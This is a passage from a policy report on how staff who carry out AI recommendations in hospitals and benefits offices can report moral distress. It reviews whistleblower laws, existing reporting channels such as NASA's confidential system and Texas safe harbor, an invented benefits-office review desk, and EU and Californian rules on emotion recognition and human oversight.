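| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019) | Workers in public and private organisations | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, public health and data protection |
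| US Whistleblower Protection Act (1989) | Most federal employees | Breaches of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| US False Claims Act | Employees and contractors, including those of private companies | Fraud against the federal government |
| California Health and Safety Code, section 1278.5 | Staff and patients of health facilities | Suspected unsafe care or conditions |

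Under all of these laws, workers need more than a feeling that something is wrong, but they do not have to prove they are right. The EU directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach the directive covers. Their motives do not matter, so distress neither helps nor harms their case. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while technically complying with it. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. Member states may go further, and France also protects people who report a threat or harm to the public interest.

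The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees, so protection depends on the employer, the state and the subject. A nurse in a federal veterans' hospital could report the discharge software as a substantial and specific danger to patients even if nobody had broken a law. The federal act also protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. At a private hospital in California, the nurse could complain under section 1278.5 that the discharges were unsafe. That section protects her complaint, but AB 2575 would also have protected the override. California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models would not help her, because it protects only certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

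What a worker writes could decide whether the law protects her. "I felt terrible about this discharge" describes only her state of mind, whereas an investigator can check a report of possible danger to a patient, such as "The software recommended discharge for a man who cannot reach the toilet and has nobody at home."

The benefits officer is in a weaker position. If she reports that a fraud model is suspending payments unlawfully, she may qualify for protection, depending on where she works and which law she thinks the agency has broken. If the suspensions are lawful but cruel, she probably won't qualify. The act does not protect a federal employee who merely disagrees with a lawful policy, and the EU directive does not list social security among its fields. Yet she may be reporting a fault in the model's target or purpose that no technical test would find.

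## Which reporting channels have worked?

Aviation has the reporting channel with the best record. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have sent NASA more than two million confidential reports of hazards and mistakes, and some of these have led to fixes. Hospitals have channels that deal more directly with moral distress, but researchers have mostly measured how staff felt afterwards and seldom checked whether the hospital removed the cause. Channels designed for AI are so new that there is little evidence of their results.

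A reporting channel can work in four ways: staff use it, the organisation fixes what they report, fewer people come to harm, or staff suffer less. It can do one of these without the others. Suppose twenty nurses object to discharge software that sends home patients who cannot look after themselves. The nurses might feel better if a manager listened to them all but changed nothing, though patients would be no safer. But if the hospital changed what the software predicts after just one nurse objected, that report would protect every patient who would otherwise have gone home too soon.

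Reports are the easiest of these results to count, but a rise in reports can mean that staff trust the channel more or that the workplace has got worse. Harm is the hardest to judge because many things besides the channel affect it.

### Moral distress consultation

Some American hospitals let staff call in consultants when they feel moral distress. The University of Virginia started such a service in 2006, after intensive care nurses there asked Ann Hamric, a nurse and researcher, for help. According to Relias Media's *Consult Service Created for Moral Distress*, she and her colleagues had tried lunchtime discussions, but staff struggled to leave their units. She then recruited about seven consultants, who worked in pairs and had to teach themselves a new method. An ordinary ethics consultation helps people work out which course is right, but these nurses believed they already knew and needed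 to find out what was stopping them from taking it.

*Moral Distress Consultation Services* (Amos, Whitehead and Epstein, 2024) describes how consultations run at two large hospitals. Any health care worker can page the service at any hour. The consultants then arrange a one-hour meeting, in person or online, at a time when as many professions as possible can attend. One consultant leads the discussion and another takes notes. The consultants explain what moral distress is, ask staff what is causing it and what keeps them from acting, and help them think of ways around those barriers. They do not read or add to the patient's records. Afterwards they send a summary to whoever asked for the meeting.

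Moral distress consultants look for causes at the level of the patient, the unit and the whole system. The University of Virginia's *Moral Distress Consultation Collaborative (MDCC)* gives a patient-level example in which a man with sickle cell disease gets too little pain relief because a clinician wrongly assumes he is seeking drugs. Causes at the unit and system levels include poor communication within a team, inefficient routines and bad hospital protocols.

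In the discharge software case, the patient-level problem is that this man cannot reach the toilet without help. At unit level, perhaps nobody on the ward is responsible for asking who will look after him. At system level, the software predicts whether patients are medically stable but not whether they can cope at home. An extra night in hospital would solve only the patient-level problem, so a consultation that stopped there would leave the software unchanged.

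Staff do not use these services much. The services at the two hospitals started in 2006 and 2015 and had completed 170 and 86 consultations by June 2023, or roughly ten a year each, although both hospitals have more than 650 beds. One consultant told Amos and her colleagues that staff turnover was part of the problem, because six months after presenting the service to a unit, you can find an entirely new group of people there who have never heard of it.

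Amos and colleagues report that neither hospital tracks whether staff carry out the strategies they come up with, so it is unclear how often a consultation fixes anything. One consultant said staff had seen the service lead to changes, especially in policies, but consultants have an interest in thinking so. The same consultant hoped managers would stop seeing the people who attend as "whiners or complainers". All the service's consultants meet regularly to review recent cases, and at these meetings they could notice if several units were struggling with the same software.

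Consultations may reduce distress slightly. *Effect of a Moral Distress Consultation Service on Moral Distress* (Epstein, Shah and Marshall, 2021) covered 21 consultations. It used the Moral Distress Thermometer to compare 30 surveys of staff before a consultation with 116 surveys of people who had attended one. Distress fell by a small but statistically significant amount, mainly in intensive care, and participants felt no more empowered than before. For her 2024 doctoral thesis, *Measuring Moral Distress and Moral Distress Consultation*, Amos had 22 people rate their distress before and after a consultation. The average fell from 5.9 to 5.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

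In Relias Media's *Some Consults Specifically Address Moral Distress*, Epstein gave two reasons for the small effect. Some people arrived with little distress and left with more, because an hour's discussion had made them realise how bad the situation was. The situation was also still going on when the meeting ended, because the group had chosen what to do but had not yet done it. She suggested that intensive care staff benefited more because they are often upset about one patient's prolonged treatment, which their own team can discuss and change. Staff elsewhere more often had problems, such as aggressive patients, that they could not solve without security staff or psychiatrists. A software fault would probably resemble the second kind of problem, because a ward team can seldom change the software by itself.

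People who attend a consultation may still understand the problem better. In Amos's study, participants tended to blame teamwork and communication before the consultation and the wider system afterwards. Consultations may therefore provide information about a faulty system, even if they do little to relieve distress. These evaluations did not measure whether consultations reduced harm to patients.

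### Programmes that change what staff are allowed to do

Most programmes for moral distress do not address its cause. Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, found 32 studies of such programmes. Thirteen were mainly educational and nine involved ethics discussions or consultations. Only one programme aimed mainly to prevent distress by removing its source, and it did so by letting nurses request a palliative care consultation on their own authority.

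Of the 21 studies that measured moral distress directly and allowed a conclusion, eight reported a significant reduction, eight found no significant change, four had mixed results and one found an increase. Five of the eight reductions came from studies without a comparison group. People often join a programme when they feel at their worst and would have improved anyway, so these are weak evidence. Two of the four randomised trials also reported a reduction, which is more encouraging, but Lang-Illievich and colleagues could not confirm that the assessors did not know who had taken part. *Registered Nurses' Moral Distress and Coping Strategies in Adult Tertiary Care* (Alfaifi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also found little evidence about organisational programmes in 25 studies of hospital nurses.

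In *Clinicians’ Perceptions About Institutional Factors in Moral Distress*, clinicians approved of policies that let nurses call in palliative care or ethics teams themselves, because nurses could then avoid a conflict with physicians. But several said that ethics consultants and risk managers had been unhelpful, and could even worsen relations with patients and families. A similar rule for AI might let a nurse ask for a second opinion on a sepsis alert without a physician's permission. This would remove part of the constraint that causes moral distress, and each request would leave a record of an alert that a nurse doubted.

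### Safe harbor in Texas

Texas gives nurses a formal way to object to an assignment and get a ruling from other nurses. A nurse invokes "safe harbor" when she believes an assignment would violate her duty to a patient. Her employer may not punish her for a request made in good faith, and the state licensing board may not discipline her. According to the Texas Board of Nursing's *SHNPR Resource*, registered nurses gained this right in 1997 and licensed vocational nurses, who have less training, in 2003. As of 2021, Texas was one of two American states that offered it.

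Melissa Beebe, the nurse who drew blood from a man with leukaemia because of a sepsis alert, works in California. In Texas, before drawing the blood, she could have handed her supervisor a short signed note giving the time, the place, who had asked her to do it and why she objected. If the patient had needed her at once, she could have objected aloud, and the supervisor would have had to record the objection. She would then have filed a full account before going home. The Texas Board of Nursing requires a peer review committee to report its findings to the chief nursing officer within 14 days of the objection, so a supervisor who delays passing on the form leaves the committee less time.

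The Texas safe harbor rules are broad enough to cover many decisions by AI. According to the Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020), a nurse can use safe harbor to question whether a physician's order is medically reasonable. The law's definition of a nurse's duty, reproduced in Justia's *2025 Texas Statutes* (2025), includes administrative decisions that directly affect her ability to fulfil that duty. A hospital rule that nurses must follow an AI alert could plausibly count as such a decision.

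Safe harbor also avoids one of the problems that led California's governor to veto AB 2575. That bill would have had a labour official handle complaints of retaliation against staff who override AI, whereas in Texas nurses judge the clinical question. However, the Texas committee decides only whether the requested act would violate the nurse's duty, and a hospital could accept its answer without examining the software.

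A nurse may usually carry out the assignment while she waits for the committee, unless doing so would be criminal or unprofessional, or she lacks the skill to do it safely. In an ordinary case the patient could therefore still have the needless blood test, but a dated record would show the nurse's objection and her reason, which is essentially a distress report. The process does not protect anything she did before she objected, so it does not help a nurse who realises the next morning that a discharge was wrong.

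It is hard to know how often safe harbor works. The Board tells nurses not to send it their requests, which stay with the employer, so it has no count of how many nurses object or how often committees agree with them. There is also no good evidence on whether the process reduces nurses' distress or harm to patients.

In the Texas Department of State Health Services' *2025 Early Career Nurses Survey* (2025), 18.2 percent of nurses in their first five years were not confident about asking about their safe harbor rights. They felt less confident about this than about any other skill in the survey. 47.8 percent felt supported by their supervisors, who would receive a safe harbor request, and 86.2 percent felt supported by their peers. The survey had 1,500 usable responses from a population of about 71,000, so the exact percentages may not hold for all new nurses.

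### Assignment despite objection

Unionised nurses in other states often use a form called "assignment despite objection". The nurse accepts the assignment, tells her supervisor that she considers it unsafe, and gives a copy of the form to her union. Most of these forms are about staffing, which can involve software because some hospitals use algorithms to estimate how many hours of nursing patients will need.

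A single form may achieve little, but a union can collect forms from many shifts and show managers a pattern. Many contracts set up a committee of nurses and managers to discuss the forms. There is no national count of the forms or their outcomes, and a large number could reflect either a union campaign or a dangerous ward.

Objections have more force when a contract lets someone outside the hospital enforce a standard. In 2023 an arbitrator ordered Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to pay about $127,000 to nurses in its neonatal intensive care unit, which had repeatedly been understaffed. The nurses' contract set staffing levels and let the arbitrator award money when the hospital didn't meet them. Such a clause would be harder to write for an AI system, because an arbitrator can check staffing by counting the nurses on a shift but would have to review cases to find out how many of a model's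 recommendations were wrong.

### NASA's confidential reports

The aviation system grew out of a crash that another crew's experience could have helped prevent. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

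The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone.

A pilot who files a report with the Aviation Safety Reporting System gets limited immunity. The FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she broke it inadvertently, reported it within ten days and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, or cases that show a lack of competence. NASA's analysts may phone her for more details. They then remove her name and anything else that could identify her, and return the part of the form with her name on it as proof that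 she filed it.

People send the system about 100,000 reports a year. When analysts see a hazard, such as a confusing chart or runway marking, they alert the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer. NASA cannot order anyone to fix the problem, but some recipients have replied that they corrected it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter with extracts from reports, so pilots can see that somebody reads them.

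It is harder to show that the reports have prevented crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but some of that improvement would have happened without the reports. After the crash of Flight 514, for example, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Charles Billings, who helped found the reporting system, warned against using its reports to calculate how often hazards occur, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. It is also unknown whether filing a report makes pilots feel better.

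Pilots mostly report slips and hazards, and rarely decisions they thought immoral. Immunity for people who report would still suit operators of AI systems, who may fear that a distress report will be used against them. The comparison is weakest for systems with a faulty purpose. Airlines do not want their aircraft to crash, so they usually welcome a warning, unlike an insurer that uses a model to refuse valid claims.

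### Freedom to Speak Up guardians

England's National Health Service has a channel that receives many reports but has a mixed record of acting on them. After Robert Francis's 2015 review of how the service treated whistleblowers, hospital trusts had to appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians. Staff can take any concern to a guardian, who passes it to someone who can deal with it and is supposed to make sure that the staff member gets an answer.

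Guardians received about 25,000 cases in 2022–23 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24. Fewer than a fifth of the 2023–24 cases involved patient safety or the quality of care, while nearly two-fifths involved inappropriate behaviour by colleagues. In about 4 percent of cases, the person said they had suffered for speaking up. Staff do use guardians, but someone looking for reports about faulty software would have to find them among thousands of complaints about colleagues.

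But fewer than half of staff in the 2025 survey were confident that their organisation would address a concern. This does not prove that guardians failed, since many respondents had never used one and confidence might have been lower without them. Still, guardians usually work for the trust whose managers they may have to challenge, and they have no power to make those managers act. The Robodebt commission's recommendations on staff feedback have a similar weakness. There is no good evidence that guardians have reduced harm to patients or moral distress among staff.

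In July 2025 the government announced that it would abolish the National Guardian's Office, which trains and supports the guardians, after Penny Dash's review of patient safety bodies. Trusts were to keep their own guardians, so staff still have someone to talk to, but the change removes the independent national body that could compare trusts and publicly criticise those that did not respond.

### Schwartz Rounds

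Schwartz Rounds are meetings where hospital staff talk about the emotional side of their work. Typically, three or four people describe a patient or an event that affected them, and a facilitator then invites others to reflect on what they heard. Participants are supposed to listen, share their own experiences, and leave problem-solving for another time.

The Rounds probably help the people who attend. Jill Maben and colleagues (2018) compared regular attenders in England with staff who did not go. The share with poor psychological wellbeing fell from 25 to 12 percent among attenders and from 37 to 34 percent among the others. Attenders were doing better from the start and the groups were not randomized, so some of the difference may be due to who could or wanted to attend. *Caring for Caregivers* (Khorsandi, Mirharooni and colleagues, 2026) also cites reviews and long-term evaluations that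 link the Rounds with less distress, more empathy and better teamwork.

Reflection may do less for moral distress than for general wellbeing. Lang-Illievich and colleagues found some significant reductions in moral distress, but none came from debriefings or from programmes based on reflection and storytelling. Alfaifi and colleagues describe a Canadian pilot in which 16 nurses took part in reflective practice. The nurses noticed changes in how they worked, but their average moral distress did not change significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

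A Round can relieve staff without the organisation learning anything. A nurse might describe the man she discharged, and feel less alone when colleagues from other wards recognise the story and comfort her. But what people say in a Round is confidential, which is part of the reason she felt able to talk, and no one has the job of turning it into a report about the software. Staff who have met in this way might later decide to report the problem together, but researchers have not established how often that happens.

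Other kinds of meeting are more likely to inform the organisation. Khorsandi and colleagues describe debriefings after critical incidents, which let staff identify improvements as well as talk about their reactions. They also mention "ethics huddles" in a burn and trauma unit, after which staff reported less moral distress. Neither finding shows that the hospital fixed the underlying problems.

### Channels for AI

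In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals voluntarily report AI safety events with identifying details removed. Hospitals can send these reports to existing patient safety organisations, independent bodies that collect and analyse reports from many hospitals. A federal law generally keeps the information these organisations receive out of court, which could reassure a nurse who is worried about blame.

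Such a scheme could spot a fault that no single hospital would notice, such as a sepsis tool that keeps flagging patients with leukaemia. But a safety event usually means a patient suffered harm or nearly did, so the man who spends a week in misery at home might not count. Someone who loses benefits might not count either, because the scheme covers only health care. It is also too early to know whether hospitals will send in many reports or developers will act on them.

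A reporting channel can fail because its reports contain too little information. Handley and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25 percent) might involve a problem with the AI itself, but 148 (34 percent) did not contain enough information to tell. If a report contains only the words "false alarm", the cause could be a faulty sensor, a bad prediction or a patient who moved. A useful form would need to record which system made the recommendation, what it recommended and why the operator disagreed.

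Some nurses have sought influence over AI before it reaches the ward. In November 2025 the University of California and the California Nurses Association agreed on a contract that, according to the union, gives nurses a role in choosing, designing and testing AI and other new technology. A nurse in that role could ask what discharge software predicts and point out that it ignores whether patients can cope at home. Correcting the software before it is used might prevent years of distress.

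Staff who have a say in buying a system may still have no say in how managers use it. At naviHealth, several staff found the algorithm helpful until managers began to treat its predictions as targets. The call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente who got lower scores for going against the software's recommendations would also need protection in their performance reviews. Contracts could require employers to consult nurses again whenever the use of a system changes, and could let an arbitrator decide disputes. There is no evidence yet that AI clauses have led to corrections, protected patients or reduced moral distress.

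### What the successful channels share

| Channel | Do staff use it? | Are causes fixed? | Does harm fall? | Do staff suffer less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral distress consultation | About ten times a year at each of two large hospitals | Consultants describe some changes, but the hospitals do not track them | No evidence | Slightly, if at all |
| Texas safe harbor | No statewide count | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
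| Assignment despite objection | Yes, but no national count | Sometimes, if a contract can be enforced | No evidence | No evidence |
| NASA's reporting system | About 100,000 reports a year | Yes, in some cases | Plausible but unproven | No evidence |
| Freedom to Speak Up guardians | More than 32,000 cases in 2023–24 | Fewer than half of staff expect action | No evidence | No evidence |
| Schwartz Rounds | Staff attend, but do not file reports | Not their purpose | No evidence | Probably, in general wellbeing |
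| AI event reporting and contract clauses | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Aviation offers the clearest comparison between a reporting channel that struggled and one that succeeded. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the first in 1975, and NASA ran the second from 1976. Pilots faced the same hazards in both years, but they trusted NASA more than the FAA, which could suspend their licences. This suggests that the person who receives a report should have no power over the person who files it. Texas applies this principle only partly to nurses' objections. Other nurses judge the objection, but the supervisor receives it and the employer runs the review committee.

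NASA's analysts also know enough about flying to tell a serious hazard from a trivial one, and they can contact the people who maintain the charts and runways. Freedom to Speak Up guardians handle many kinds of complaint and often have to rely on managers to investigate. A guardian who received a report about discharge software would need help from someone who understood both the software and how patients are cared for at home.

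An independent, expert reporting channel is enough only if the organisation wants to fix the problem. Mount Sinai paid its nurses because an arbitrator could force it to, and an insurer that profits from wrongful refusals would probably need similar pressure from a regulator or a court. There are too few successes to tell which of these features matters most, or whether a channel that suits pilots would work as well for a benefits officer.

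## How could an organisation collect and act on these reports?

Nobody appears to have tested a complete system for collecting distress reports about AI decisions and acting on them. An organisation would have to combine methods that others have used for different purposes, such as a 0 to 10 distress scale from nursing, NASA's practice of removing names from pilots' reports, and the 14-day limit on safe harbor reviews in Texas.

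In this invented example, a benefits office has 60 caseworkers and an AI system that recommends suspending people's payments. The system makes 2,400 recommendations a month, 40 per caseworker. Caseworkers can reject most of these themselves, but they need a supervisor's permission to reject a suspension for a missed appointment.

### What the caseworker writes

A caseworker who feels she did wrong by carrying out a recommendation can fill in a form with four entries.

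| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision | Payment suspended for a missed appointment, with the case number and date |
| How distressing it was, from 0 to 10 | 8 |
| What seemed wrong | "She was in hospital that day. The letter is in her file." |
| What I was free to do | "I needed my supervisor's permission to reject it. I asked, and he said no." |

The rating covers one decision, whereas nurses who use the Moral Distress Thermometer rate the past two weeks. The rating helps the office see which decisions trouble staff most, but it should not determine whether anyone reads the report. A report rated 3 with a hospital letter attached is better evidence of a fault than a report rated 10 that gives no reason. The last entry distinguishes a caseworker who disagreed but went along with the system from one who could not refuse.

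Caseworkers should be able to file late, perhaps up to 60 days after the decision, because some will only learn afterwards what happened to the family. The office would also promise not to discipline anyone for honest mistakes they report promptly, much as American aviation regulators do for pilots.

### Who reads it, and how soon they must answer

The forms go to a review desk of two people, an experienced caseworker and a data analyst. They work for the agency's auditor, not for the managers who run the AI system. They can phone the caseworker who filed the form for details, and they remove her name before showing anyone else what she wrote.

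In an office of 60 people, a manager with the case number could identify the person who made a report even if the name were removed, because the case log records who handled each file. The desk would therefore mix the reported files with others of the same type before showing them to managers.

The desk groups reports by decision type, such as suspensions for missed appointments. It reads every report but opens a full review of a type only when at least three caseworkers have reported it in the same month. It counts caseworkers, not reports, so one person cannot trigger a review by reporting repeatedly. For rare types, two caseworkers in three months would be enough. If a report describes immediate danger, such as a diabetic who cannot buy food, the desk phones the head of the office that day.

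The threshold of three people is only a starting guess. A high threshold would miss many faults if fear keeps most staff from reporting, but in a group of 60, three people could easily object to a type of decision that is sound. The office should raise the threshold if most reviews find no fault.

Once a review opens, the office has 14 days to give all 60 caseworkers a written answer explaining what the desk found and what will change, or why nothing will. If the office misses the deadline, it must stop carrying out suspensions of that type until it answers. Some people would then receive money they were not entitled to. The office can usually recover an overpayment later, but it cannot undo the harm to a family that has gone without food for two weeks.

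### One month of reports

In its first month the desk receives 38 reports.

| Decision type | Recommendations | Overrides | Distress reports | Caseworkers who reported | Appeals won, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment | 800 | 16 (2%) | 22 | 14 | 21 of 28 |
| Wages recorded under the claimant's name | 900 | 180 (20%) | 12 | 9 | 14 of 30 |
| Address shared with a possible partner | 400 | 8 (2%) | 2 | 2 | 9 of 12 |
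| Unexplained bank deposits | 240 | 72 (30%) | 1 | 1 | 2 of 9 |
| Time abroad | 60 | 1 (2%) | 1 | 1 | 0 of 1 |

Missed appointments and wage records both pass the threshold. Caseworkers carried out 784 of the 800 suspensions for missed appointments. The desk examines the 22 suspensions they reported and, separately, a random sample of 50 from the 784 they carried out.

In 14 of the 50 sampled cases (28 percent), the office's own records contained a good reason for the absence. Eight claimants had been in hospital or with a sick child, and the office had sent the other six claimants' appointment letters to old addresses. If the sample is typical, the office wrongly suspended about 220 people that month. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 140 to 330.

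Of the 22 reported cases, 15 (68 percent) were wrongful, more than twice the rate among randomly chosen cases. The reports also pointed to a problem about ten times as large as the one the caseworkers had described. The office would have missed this larger problem if it had corrected only the reported cases.

The head of the office decides that nobody will lose money for a missed appointment until a caseworker has checked the hospital and address records and tried to phone the claimant. Caseworkers no longer need permission to reject these recommendations. The office also reopens all 784 suspensions and pays back the people who had a good reason for missing their appointment.

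In the second month the desk draws another 50 cases. If both reports and wrongful suspensions have fallen, the change has probably worked. If reports have fallen but the new sample has as many wrongful suspensions as the old one, staff may have given up on reporting.

The wage-record review finds that the software sometimes mixes up people who have the same name. Four of 50 sampled suspensions (8 percent) were wrongful, which suggests that about 58 of the 720 suspensions caseworkers carried out were wrongful. The software team adds a check of identity numbers.

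At 20 minutes a file, reading the 38 reported cases and the 100 sampled cases would take about 46 hours, a little over one person's working week. A larger agency would need more reviewers, but the time needed for each review would not grow with the number of suspensions, because a sample of 50 is about as informative for 8,000 cases as for 800.

### Reading distress alongside other records

Distress reports are easier to interpret next to the log of overrides.

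| | Many overrides | Few overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Many distress reports** | Staff catch errors but worry about those they cannot correct. Check the recommendations they accepted. | Staff think decisions are wrong but feel unable to refuse. Review these decisions first. |
| **Few distress reports** | Staff freely correct a poor system, or reject its advice out of habit. Check the overrides. | The system works well, or staff have stopped noticing or reporting its faults. Check a random sample. |

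Staff filed many reports about missed appointments but overrode few of the recommendations. Of the 22 reports, 18 mentioned the need for a supervisor's permission. A manager who had only the log would have seen that staff accepted 98 percent of the recommendations, and might have concluded that they agreed with them.

Caseworkers often had a payslip in the file that let them reject a wage-record match. They were distressed about cases where they suspected a mistake but had no payslip to prove it, so the desk sampled the suspensions they had carried out rather than the ones they had stopped.

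Caseworkers rejected 30 percent of the recommendations about bank deposits, but only one caseworker was distressed enough to file a report. Most of the rejected recommendations concerned birthday money or small loans from relatives, and a caseworker could dismiss each one in a minute. The software team should still reduce these false alarms because they could cause alert fatigue. The desk should also check whether caseworkers give some groups of claimants the benefit of the doubt more often than others.

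Shared-address cases produced few reports and few overrides, and the office might have ignored them on those figures alone. But claimants won nine of the 12 appeals. The caseworker sees only two names at one address and doesn't know, as the claimant does, that the other person is her lodger. The desk cannot work out the error rate from 12 appeals, but they are a good reason to draw a sample. Claimants' complaints can help in the same way if the office records which decision type each one concerns. Complaints often arrive sooner than appeals, which may concern suspensions from months earlier.

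To learn more about the caseworkers who never file a report, the desk could invite all 60 caseworkers each quarter to rate five of their own recent decisions, chosen at random. If everyone replied, it would have 300 ratings, including many for decisions that troubled nobody. These ratings would give a much better estimate of how common distress is than a count of voluntary reports.

### Where each kind of fault should go

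The desk should work out from the files what kind of fault a caseworker has found. If the output is faulty, as when the software confused two people's wages, the report goes to the software team.

The office wanted to suspend people who refused to cooperate, but its rule targeted missed appointments, which are a poor sign of refusal. All 50 people in the sample had missed an appointment, so a test of the software would have scored it 50 out of 50. The report has to reach the manager who chose the rule, because the software team has nothing to repair.

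If the desk finds an old memo in which managers predicted that the rule would catch people in hospital, and calculated the money saved because few of them would appeal, the rule's purpose is faulty. A report to these managers would probably achieve as little as Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt did.

The desk cannot solve this problem alone, because the agency pays the desk's staff and could close it. Every report, and every answer the office gives, should therefore also go automatically to an outside body such as an ombudsman or a regulator. That way, a caseworker can get her report past her managers without accusing them of anything, and the desk does not have to decide when to bypass them. The outside body could compare offices, order an investigation or refer the matter to a court. If a suspension is lawful but cruel, the outside body may only be able to publish how many caseworkers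 objected and why, which would at least inform the legislators who can change the law.

### Why not detect distress automatically?

European Union law mostly prohibits employers from measuring distress with cameras or voice analysis, which some might prefer because caseworkers would not have to fill in anything. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the medical exception does not extend to general monitoring for stress or burnout. The Act's drafters doubted that such systems are reliable, and thought employees depend too much on their employers to be safe from misuse.

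European regulators had objected to this kind of monitoring before the Act. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy law by using AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices, and told it to stop.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaches have been punishable by fines since 2 August 2025 (Lewis Silkin, 2025). Amendments to the Act in July 2026 postponed other duties but did not suspend the existing bans (Steptoe, 2026).

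California's own ban, AB 1883, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from her nervous system. The law applies to public employers, so it would cover a Californian benefits office. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft described such practices as invasive and scientifically questionable. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, but the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) warns that penalties could add up quickly if each employee or each use counts as a separate violation.

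The two laws may treat written reports differently. The European Commission's guidelines leave written text outside the EU ban, so an employer there might be able to use software to score how upset the writers of distress reports were, subject to privacy law. California's ban could well cover the same software, because its definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications. The benefits office can avoid the question by having people read the reports. Caseworkers supply their own ratings, and the case number is enough to sort reports by decision type, so the desk doesn't need AI to infer anyone's feelings.

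Even if emotion detection were legal and accurate, it would be a poor substitute for reports. A camera might show that a caseworker looked upset, but not whether the cause was the suspension or a text message from home. Monitoring would also let managers identify the people who disliked the system, and staff who knew this would learn to hide their reactions.

A voluntary system can become a way of monitoring staff if managers require every caseworker to file a report each month, rank staff by their average rating, or send those with high ratings for counselling. To prevent this, the desk should never give managers individual caseworkers' ratings, and nobody should have to explain why she has not filed a report.

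### What European law requires of overseers and employers

Distress reports could help employers meet duties that the EU's AI Act will impose, although the Act does not require employers to collect them. The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly covers how providers design high-risk systems. It requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, reject its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

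The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that normal use may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must tell the provider and the market authority without undue delay and suspend the system.

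Distress reports could help the invented office meet both duties. If it named its caseworkers as overseers, the 18 reports about supervisors' permission would be evidence that the caseworkers lacked the authority the law requires. And after a review found that 28 percent of sampled suspensions were wrongful, the office would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a risk. Some employers may therefore prefer not to collect reports, which is another reason to send copies to an outside body.

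These duties are not yet in force. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public authorities' decisions about essential benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market may have longer, provided their design doesn't change significantly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the delay came partly from missing technical standards, most of which were still being developed.

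The law may also rely too much on awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A caseworker can understand automation bias and still approve a recommendation because she has three minutes to decide and needs permission to refuse. Under the amended Article 4, employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

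### Helping staff notice what is wrong

The reporting system depends on caseworkers having the time and motivation to look at the cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistake they knew the AI tended to make.

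The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job satisfaction into twelve considerations for designers. The workshops did not test whether these ideas for better oversight jobs help people catch more errors, but the benefits office could apply them cheaply. It could let caseworkers spend most of their time on doubtful cases, give them paid time to write reports, and tell them each month which faults the desk had confirmed, so they could learn which of their objections had been right.

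Staff who have grown used to a bad rule may need help noticing its faults. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried group sessions modelled on how early monastic communities made decisions. Each participant considered an AI system alone and wrote down the risk and the recommendation that seemed most important to them. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading their notes aloud, without comment, while the others wrote down what they heard. In the longest session, small groups then ranked the recommendations.

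The researchers ran three small pilots in 2024, with 13 employees of a company in Milan, 20 participants at an AI ethics workshop, and 15 students. The employees discussed an assistant their company was developing, rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness, and produced recommendations that the company used in later work. The workshop participants discussed a fictional university and tended to use stock phrases such as "checking for bias". This suggests the benefits office should use its own cases. None of the pilots tested whether people oversaw a real system better afterwards.

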